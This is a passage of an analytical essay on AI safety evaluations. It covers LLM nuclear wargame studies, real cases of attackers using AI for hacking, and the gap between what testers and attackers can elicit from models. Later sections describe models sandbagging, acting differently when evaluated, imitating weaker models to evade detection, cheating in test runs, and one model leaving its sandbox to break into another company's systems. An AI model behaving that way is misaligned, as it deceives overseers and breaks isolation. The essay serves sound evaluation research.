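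Still, the scoring can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 played very differently under the same scoring. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in only 17% of its games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six out of eight games. Payne hypothesizes that training on human preferences made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which also differed. The scenarios with deadlines included the one that demanded a first strike.

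A much simpler game isolates the effect of a deadline. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model choose each round whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking a passive opponent, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while passive. Every game could last ten rounds, but the players knew this in only one version. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times across four models.

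| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Length unknown | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Length known to be ten rounds | 100% |
| Public messages allowed | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts that a known ending leads to attack. In the last round, there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is the better move. Both sides can foresee this, so they have no peace to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The models may have reasoned this out or recognised a textbook problem. Adding one sentence about the length of the game changed the outcome from a mixed record to certain war. Chupilkin tested no human players and doesn't claim that states would behave the same way.

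Wording matters in richer games too. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the prospect of American coercion, and prompts that stressed international law brought escalation back to near its usual level. Language can also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

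### Is it a category error?

Panda and Reddie think people have drawn the wrong kind of conclusion from Payne's study. They see wargames as a way to study human judgment, so they think a game without humans provides data about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. They call it a "category error" to treat such a game as a wargame. They don't object to studying how models behave, and they describe Payne's paper as more careful than the headlines about it.

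One proposed explanation for the escalation is that the models learned from public writing about nuclear war. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts would be missing from the text a model is trained on.

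This is plausible but can't fully explain the behavior, because GPT-5.2 had the same training text when it held back in open-ended games and when it launched nuclear strikes under a deadline. Skewed training text might explain why a model argues like a Cold War strategist once a game calls for one, but something else must explain when that happens. Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the idea that training on human preferences makes models more likely to escalate. In his paper, Payne proposes nearly the opposite, that this training restrained GPT-5.2 until a deadline overcame the restraint.

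Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that AI escalation in wargames comes from the game itself. Their paper *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. Earlier work had led them to expect escalation. In one earlier study, summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models each ran eight simulated countries, and none of the models de-escalated over the course of a crisis.

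League and Dawson's players, by contrast, first set their own goals and ended the crisis without war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. When Red was given new tactical nuclear weapons, the crisis still ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. Then League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their result is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a list. They say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose from a list. That would be an inexpensive way to settle a question that people have so far written about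 more than they have tested.

They also want to widen the definition of a wargame to include any decision-maker, since governments may soon make decisions with AI advice. This answers Panda and Reddie's point about definitions but does not answer their main warning. League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about how humans would fight.

Still, "category error" is too strong if it means that a model's moves could never be evidence about people. Researchers can test whether models and people play alike, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Payne writes that simulation is a powerful tool "only if properly calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning", so he and his critics disagree less than their exchange suggests. He already sees some human patterns in the games, such as wishful thinking in GPT-5.2's forecasts. But a resemblance to famous theories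 of strategy is weak evidence of calibration when the models were trained on those theories.

Calibration is hard at the highest levels of escalation because there are no real cases to compare with. Running more games doesn't help, since every run of the same model repeats the same bias. But researchers could start by having people play Payne's game under the same rules. Panda and Reddie mention that human players also seem to overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and League and Dawson warn that games in general push players towards action. If human teams also used nuclear weapons in most games, the 95% figure would mainly be a result of the game itself. If they mostly didn't, the 95% figure would be much better evidence that the models differ from people.

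### Jobs other than playing the enemy

Panda and Reddie see more promise in using models to support human players. A model can write the background to a crisis, draft the news and intelligence reports that arrive between rounds, and prepare answers to questions players might ask. It can check a scenario for contradictions before anyone plays it. After the game, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a player's stated reasons didn't match their decision. These jobs take experienced staff a lot of time, and an organiser can check most of the output.

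Panda and Reddie also suggest that a model could help players think through an adversary's likely responses. They say none of their proposed uses requires a model to simulate human strategic judgment, but this one does, because listing what an adversary might do is a small simulation of that adversary. The player can reject a bad suggestion, which makes this safer than letting the model take a player's place, but the suggestions may still shape what the player considers. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that offer nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem more normal.

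The choice of country could also affect the advice. In their benchmark, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of that difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but it may also be an exaggerated stereotype from the training data. Nobody can tell which without expert answers to the same questions.

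### An attacker with nothing to lose

For tests of AI misuse, the wargames show that a simulated adversary can be too aggressive as well as too restrained. The same model can be either, depending on the goal, the deadline and the consequences of failure. An evaluator who sets these conditions may determine the result without realizing it.

Consider a criminal who has a chance $p$ of gaining $V$ from an attack and a chance $q$ of being caught, which would cost $L$. Attacking is worthwhile if

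$$pV > qL.$$

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 5% chance of leading to a prison sentence that the criminal would pay $400,000 to avoid. The expected gain is $10,000 and the expected loss is $20,000, so a sensible criminal wouldn't attack. A model attacking a practice network faces no prison sentence, so $L$ is zero, and if told to break in, it should attack every time. The test can still measure $p$ quite well, but it doesn't measure how many criminals would try, because the evaluator removed the main reason not to.

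Adding a penalty to the instructions would help only if the model responds to it as a person would, and League and Dawson give a reason to doubt that. In their games set in the Napoleonic wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that imitates a known hacking group might likewise repeat the group's most famous attack even after the defences that made it worthwhile have changed.

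Evaluators could adapt League and Dawson's proposed experiment to test how much their own rules affect a simulated attacker's behavior. They would run the same attacker on the same practice network, with and without an assigned goal, and with and without a penalty for getting caught. If the attacker's decision to continue or give up depends mostly on those settings, evaluators shouldn't use its persistence to forecast what real attackers would do.

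## Do real attacks look like the ones the tests assume?

Real attackers choose their own goals and face real penalties. AI companies now publish accounts of some they have caught, which can be used to check the threat models behind the tests. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) summarises how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, approach the risk of hacking. Most members worry about models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and about models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. They generally set no threshold for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, although the forum says such groups may be able to do the most harm.

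Many tests also assume that the attacker works alone, uses one model in one session, attacks a target someone else chose, and relies on technical skill.

### Who used the models, and for what

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and political activists. They used Claude for hacking, but also for influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. These are five of the hacking cases:

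| Attacker | Targets | Work that AI did | Work that people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Parts of every stage | Directed intrusions, refined the AI's instructions |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Continuous scouting and research into software flaws | Used the results, joined in some intrusions |
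| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Companies with valuable customer data | In one case, nearly all of a theft affecting about 200 organisations | Set general goals |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Scouting, reviewing code, checking findings | Directed the agents |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking firms, then AI companies | Tested many routes in parallel | Set the scope for each target |

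In most of the hacking operations, AI carried out steps itself or coordinated other AI agents. People still picked the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that attackers mostly added AI to their existing ways of working. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware that used AI during live operations, and its May 2026 edition described "industrial-scale" use. Attackers probably did automate more over this period, but some of the difference may come from the companies' products, since a coding agent attracts different misuse from a chatbot.

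### Fewer people or less skill?

Anthropic's cases support the claim that sophisticated attacks now require fewer people, but they give less support to its stronger conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian group was skilled long before it had Claude. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29, which is one of the five groups that Balassone and colleagues had Claude imitate. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had already interned at a security company.

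The French-speaking activist comes closest to the lone novice described in the threat models. But nobody can rerun the campaign to see how much the same person would have achieved without Claude. RAND's trial had a control group, which these cases lack, but its participants used chatbots rather than agents.

A larger sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in how they orchestrated the AI's work, not in technical skill.

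If that is right, trials that sort participants by security expertise, as RAND's did, should also measure how well those participants manage AI agents. However, a company may be finding the difference that is easiest to observe, since it can see orchestration directly in its logs but has to guess at a user's skill.

The developers' two main thresholds cover novices who receive help from AI and fully autonomous attackers. They also miss skilled teams that direct AI agents, which is what several of Anthropic's main cases look like. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI. The Russian group used AI at every stage, which is some evidence against that, although the group may have used it heavily without gaining much.

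### Several models, long campaigns and changing targets

Evidence from real attacks does not support the assumption that an attacker uses only one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. The French-speaking activist had AI agents check findings from several models. When one model refuses a request, an attacker can take that request to another, so testing a model alone can miss what it contributes when used with others. Both of the February biology trials gave participants several models, which was more realistic.

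One session is also too short for a campaign. The Chinese-speaking group saved its target lists and progress between sessions, and some of its agents kept working while their owners were away. Balassone and colleagues gave their simulated hacker groups five and a half hours, which is a plausible length for a single break-in. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

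Attackers may not pay for the computing they use, either. The activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys, which also made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners. A test that stops after a set number of attempts or dollars is limited by the evaluator's budget, which may be much smaller than the value of the computing an attacker can steal.

A fixed target is realistic for some attackers but not others. The Russian group kept returning to Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, though it sometimes reached them through other companies. The Russian-speaking criminal in the table moved from hotel bookings to the AI industry and attacked about 30 companies in four days, making small changes for each one. A test with one fixed company would not let the simulated attacker move on to another.

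The same criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is rare evidence of how long a real attacker persists, which is hard to measure in contests and simulations. But Anthropic disrupted the operation, so nobody knows when the criminal would have given up. Statisticians call such data *censored*, because observation ends before the event of interest happens. The same is true for every attacker a company bans, so a list of bans can't show when a realistic simulated attacker should give up.

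Purely technical tests also leave out much of what these attackers did, such as tricking employees, running scams and extorting victims. One attacker, who had broken into and extorted two companies, also claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

### Decisions that attackers gave to the model

Some attackers also let AI make choices that testers usually assume a person makes. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a criminal who let Claude decide which data to steal, set the ransom based on the victims' finances, and work out how to pressure them psychologically.

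If a real attacker leaves a decision to Claude, a test can use Claude to make the same decision. Simulated attackers' tactics could therefore become more realistic even if models never get better at playing attackers. The test's prompts and tools would still have to resemble the real attacker's, because they affect what the model decides.

That argument doesn't extend to the decisions people still make themselves. The Chinese-speaking group's agents scouted targets around the world, but its members did hands-on hacking only against victims inside China. An evaluator with a perfect copy of the group's agents could not have predicted that.

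### PHP2Shell as a forecast

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take over a server. According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI called the pair one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said AI had found them before attackers did. Details leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would break into servers faster than owners could update them.

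They were right that attackers would move quickly. The first known attempt came on October 17, four days before the fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, dozens of experts said that most of the available attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*).

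SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of October 26, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which were deliberately easy to break into. There was no sign of mass exploitation and no confirmed public report of a break-in at a real organisation, though the article warned that one might have gone unreported.

Within days, the Israeli security company Dream published evidence of a campaign by a suspected Chinese group. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 in four countries and broke into 24, mostly on October 23 and 24. They went further with only two of the 24, both apparently in a network affiliated with the US government. Another security company had counted at least six successful attacks.

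Dream's evidence that the group used AI is reasonable but indirect. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) mentions an installation of Claude Code, a hacking platform set up to use two Chinese models, and nearly 40 scripts whose style suggested AI had helped to write them. This suggests that the attackers used several models, but it doesn't show how much longer the attack would have taken without them. The attackers had also tailored the attack to one kind of firewall, as many experts had said they would need to. That looks more like the work of a skilled team with AI than that of a novice.

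The forecast of a mass attack was wrong when judged by the number of break-ins, at least in the weeks that followed. In early December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which would be an odd question if thousands of break-ins were known by then. One explanation, which Tsai (2026) collected in *PHP2Shell*, is that the attack worked on quiet test machines but rarely on busy servers. If so, forecasters did not allow for the difference between laboratory and real-world conditions.

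But the lack of a mass attack doesn't show that one was impossible. The warnings led owners to update their servers or take them offline, as Japanese banks did, so nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been without the warnings. The head of the security company Trail of Bits also said that the company had a much better attack, which worked reliably on ordinary servers, and the company kept it private.

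The episode also shows how misleading a count of attempts can be. Officials knew of no success among millions of attempts, while the suspected Chinese group broke into 10% of the firewalls on its final list. A risk model that applied the 10% success rate to the millions of attempts would have predicted hundreds of thousands of break-ins. But the two numbers describe different attackers, and the suspected Chinese group had rejected almost 99% of the firewalls it started with.

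The next flaw like this would be a good test of simulated experts. On the first day, a simulated panel and a human one could each estimate the chance of, say, 10,000 confirmed break-ins within a month. Researchers could soon check these estimates, unlike most estimates about attackers. Each panel would have to allow for how defenders would react.

### What the companies don't see

The October 26 report was out of date by only a few days, because Dream happened to find the attackers' files. Other attackers may stay hidden for much longer. Anthropic finds misuse through detection software, its own staff, outside partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. These methods probably catch careless people more often than careful ones. A company also sees little of what happens on its rivals' services, and possibly nobody sees what an attacker does with an open model on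 a private computer.

Companies then choose which cases to publish, which can skew the evidence in the opposite direction, toward skilled attackers. Suppose that 1,000 attackers misuse a company's model, and 100 of them are highly skilled. The company catches and bans half of the unskilled attackers (450) and a tenth of the skilled ones (10). It then describes ten striking cases, five of them involving skilled attackers. Skilled people make up 10% of the attackers, about 2% of the bans and 50% of the published cases.

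Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse", so forecasters can't use them to estimate how common each kind of attacker is. The cases do show that certain kinds of attacker exist, which is enough to reject the idea that all attackers are lone novices with one model.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and cites Mythos's safeguards as an explanation. The safeguards may well have worked, but an attacker who could get past them might also be good at avoiding detection, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds.

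Reports from AI companies can also make AI seem more central to hacking than it is. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools*, an October 2026 advisory from US agencies and their allies, describes a hacking campaign. The advisory's summary mentions automated scanning and hands-on work but not AI. The software flaws it lists date from 2014 to 2023, and attackers who can still get in through old flaws don't need a model to find new ones.

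The rarest attacks are the hardest to learn about. If a catastrophic attack has a 5% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that two years will pass without one. If the annual chance is 1%, the probability of two years without one is 98%. Two years without an attack therefore provide almost no evidence about which estimate is right.

Near misses could help, but they are ambiguous too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw on a wide scale, in an attack that Google believes AI helped develop. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" this, but nobody can measure the damage the attack would have done.

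Most of the detailed cases also concern hacking, and they may be a poor guide to biological attacks. A hacker can try 240 targets and keep the 24 where the attack works, but somebody trying to make a virus can't spread the risk of failure in the same way, and each failure uses up time and materials.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and security analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. An AI company can see what an attacker asked for but often not what damage followed, while investigators working with victims can see the damage but often not what the attacker asked the AI to do. Google already has some of both kinds of information. Its May report drew on activity in Gemini and on investigations by its security firm Mandiant.

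Such a database could even help estimate how many attackers both sides miss. Suppose AI companies identify $n_1$ groups that use AI in attacks, investigators independently identify $n_2$, and $m$ groups appear on both lists. Biologists who count wild animals would estimate the total as

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one list has 100 groups, the other has 60, and 12 groups are on both, the estimated total is 500, although the lists together contain only 148. The true number would probably be higher, because careful attackers avoid both kinds of detection, and because companies already share tips, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Even from a low estimate, evaluators would learn that most of the attackers they want to imitate are missing from the cases they are using as a guide.

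## When does a failed test show that attackers would fail too?

Evaluators can't observe attackers who avoid detection, but they can test the models those attackers might use. If skilled testers try hard to get something dangerous out of a model and fail, its developer may conclude that attackers would fail too, and inability arguments depend on this inference.

Let $T$ be the best performance the testers got, $A$ the best that attackers could get, and $D$ the level at which the model becomes dangerous. A failed test shows that $T < D$. The developer wants to conclude that $A < D$, which requires

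$$A - T < D - T.$$

The left side is the elicitation gap and the right side is how far the model fell short. If the model fell far short, the conclusion can hold even with a fairly large gap, but a narrow failure proves little. Nobody can measure $A$ directly, so testers try to shrink the gap and allow a margin for what remains. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, made rough estimates of that margin in a report on improvements made after training, using agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

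### What each method is meant to rule out

A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. The software might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse or give up with most of its budget unused. METR (2024) calls these "spurious" failures in its guidelines on elicitation. An attacker could easily fix them, so testers should fix them too or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical point, have no obvious fix. Testers should try to reduce them on practice tasks but accept any that remain in the final test.

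| Method | What testers do | Explanation it is meant to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | State the goal clearly and let the model reason | The model misunderstood the task |
| Tools and scaffolding | Add a command line, a browser and software that lets the model work in steps | The model had no means of doing the task |
| Repeated attempts | Run the task many times | The model was unlucky |
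| Helpful-only version | Use a model without training to refuse | The model was able but unwilling |
| Task-specific training | Train on examples of similar tasks | The model had an ability that it didn't use, or hid |

At the end of an evaluation, METR wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it that much. This is a good check, because without it the declaration shows only that the testers have run out of ideas. METR described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

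### Results that changed when someone tried harder

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in small programs. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, then reran some of the tests. Meta had told the models to answer without reasoning and had not let them run the program. Glazunov and Brand let the models reason, gave them tools such as a debugger and allowed several attempts. On one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

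Less than half of that gain came from repeated attempts. With Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20 after 20 attempts, while with the tools it scored 0.71 on a single attempt. Wording mattered more for a weaker model. Meta's prompt hadn't mentioned that the program contained a flaw, and adding one sentence that said so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

On a second set, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of those tasks had an unintended easy solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The effort to get better results had revealed a flaw in the test as well as more ability in the model. Glazunov and Brand still thought models needed substantial progress before they could matter much to a security researcher's daily work. Meta's conclusion was therefore probably right for 2024, even though Meta's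 test couldn't support it.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, collects other cases. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic scored the newer Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, so the difference between the testers was ten times the difference between the models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so something other than elicitation may explain part of the gap. Google DeepMind raised one score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

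These cases are historical, and the post calls its examples "cherry-picked". They show that the gap can be huge, but not how large it usually is.

More recent comparisons have found much smaller gaps. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 performed better with their developers' own coding software than with METR's general-purpose software. Neither difference was statistically significant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three sets of open-source software on 50 tasks, and pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points.

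The results are compatible, because Meta's original test didn't let models reason, while the newer studies compare one sensible setup with another. The first few fixes to a poor setup probably bring most of the benefit. But in the 2026 study of coding agents, the amount of text a model processed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, so two setups with similar scores can cost an attacker very different amounts.

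### A 2% chance, fifty times

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one success, $1-(1-p)^n$, applies to testers too. With a 2% chance per try and 50 tries, it gives

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

If a model succeeds on 2% of tries, a tester who stops after ten will see no success 82% of the time and might report that the model can't do the task. Even 50 failures in a row wouldn't show that an attacker would fail. That result would be unsurprising if the true rate were 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 500 tries would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

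Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and repetition adds little if a model solves some tasks every time and others never. In one version of the corrected CyberSecEval tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt. If every attempt at every task had a 26% chance of success, ten attempts would have raised the score to 0.95. The actual score was 0.32 after ten attempts and still 0.32 after 20.

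An attacker may learn from a failure, but a failed break-in can also alert the defender and make every later attempt harder. The formula can therefore be wrong in either direction.

The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy when a successful attack crashes a program, but somebody with 50 plans for making a virus, one of which would work, may have no way to tell which.

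### How testers elicit now

The UK AI Security Institute has changed how it tests hacking skills because newer models make better use of long runs. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the institute raised the limit on each run from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many attackers could easily afford that, so a tester who sets a lower limit to save money may miss capabilities that attackers would find.

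The institute's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) treats capability as a curve that rises with the token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. The institute measures the length of a hacking task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set was 12 hours when the institute described the set in May.

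The institute is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing stops helping the model complete harder tasks. A failure above that budget is much better evidence that attackers would fail too than a failure below it. But the budget applies only to a particular model and setup, and with a better method, more computing could start to help again.

More computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tests, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. METR's researcher found that raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result on METR's software tasks. The institute saw large gains on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but both findings could be right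 if most of the benefit comes early.

The strongest models are failing fewer hacking tests. In May the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest narrow tasks, even with the small budget. Its testers now need harder tasks to find the models' limits.

Developers differ a lot in what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight of them. Anthropic reported using helpful-only models in its tests for chemical and biological weapons, and revising prompts after studying failures. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, and Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50. OpenAI also used custom training, but didn't say in which tests. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five companies.

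Outside evaluators don't always have complete information either. METR based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. If a developer has overlooked a better elicitation method, an outside evaluator who relies on the developer's account may overlook it too.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the companies that sign it to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk, and to give testers enough computing power, engineering support and access to the least restricted version of the model. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. This standard is a sensible minimum, but testers can't match the relevant attackers without knowing what those attackers can do.

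### Clymer's two substitutions

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer (2025) divides the problem in two. Human attackers might get more out of a model than the testers did, and the model might behave more dangerously in real use than in the test. In both cases, testers replace something they don't trust with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous.

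Clymer thinks that whether human attackers would fail too depends mostly on how their labour and skill compare with the testers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably both larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. The contractors can't match everyone who works on improving open models, but they can read the same published methods as the terrorists.

That argument works only if the testers keep repeating the test and the developer can respond. When somebody publishes a better method, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add restrictions, but one that has released the model's weights can only repeat the test.

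For the model's own behaviour, a developer can prompt a helpful-only version and argue that it has nothing left to hide. Clymer breaks this argument into three assumptions:

1. The developer has listed all the plausible ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely.

A failed test may not show that attackers would fail if the developer overlooked something. For example, a model asked to fool a detector might write what a person would write, even though a less human approach would work better.

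The second assumption is reasonable for habits that appear in many situations, such as refusing harmful requests, but weaker for habits that appear only on a few important tasks. A model could be helpful in thousands of training examples and still *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, on the one test that decides its release.

Clymer defended the third assumption on the grounds that models at the time seemed barely able to plan such deception. A developer could also check for it by looking for scores that break the trend from smaller to larger models, or for a model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones. This defence is weaker now. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which leading models behaved differently during evaluations and lowered their performance to match weaker systems.

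Alternatively, the developer can train the model on the dangerous task. The developer then has to assume that any sandbagging would also appear on the training tasks, that the training would penalise it, and that the penalty would remove it.

Clymer's example for the first of these has ten dangerous tasks, five chosen at random for training and five kept for the test. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set and so is never used in training. If it sandbags on two, the chance that training misses both is 22%. Selective sandbagging is therefore harder to remove, although a strange failure on one important task may also be easier to notice. Making the training tasks nearly identical to the test tasks would help, but the training might then teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had.

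The second assumption fails when people can't demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to copy the experts could make it worse at those tasks.

The third can fail because the developer has too few examples, or because the model sandbags so rarely that training does little to correct it. In reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, a model might also avoid the strategies that would reveal its ability. Clymer thinks developers could often fix that by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it did. Clymer worries less about models cleverly resisting training than about "more boring failures", such as too few demonstrations.

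### Models that hold back

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but performed normally. A second team had to identify the two sandbagging models.

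In the first phase, the second team could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three of the other models. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than random guessing would achieve on average. The sandbaggers were hardest to detect when they had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. This also undermines the idea that a strange pattern of scores would reveal them.

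A second result is more encouraging for dangerous-capability tests. Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made it a poor way to identify the ones that were. But evaluators who want to know what a model can do only need to see its full performance, and don't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

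The method requires a correct example of the task being tested, because training on other tests didn't work, as Clymer's analysis would predict. Such an example is easy to produce for an exam question but hard for the most dangerous tasks, such as a long attack that nobody has carried out. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models trained to sandbag unless given a password may be easier to fix than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

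Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, remains difficult to detect. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes work differently on different models and struggle to recognise new kinds of deception. *Propensities Please* (2026) raises the more basic problem that nobody may know how well the model could have done.

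That study compares two versions of a test. In one, the model just answers a question. In the other, it first reads a warning that it has already answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. If the model does worse with the warning, it is probably holding back, even if nobody knows its true ability. The comparison fails if the model holds back in both versions. The researchers instructed the model to underperform on such tests, so the design can't show how often models do this without being told.

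### When testers are stronger than attackers

Models can also do things that a test's designers didn't plan for. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal hacking test had left their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026) reports that five models cheated in 8 to 14% of the institute's hacking test runs. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers left behind, its success has little bearing on real attacks. But if it finds an unexpected way into the target, a real attacker might be able to do the same. Testers therefore have to read the transcripts before deciding which successes to count.

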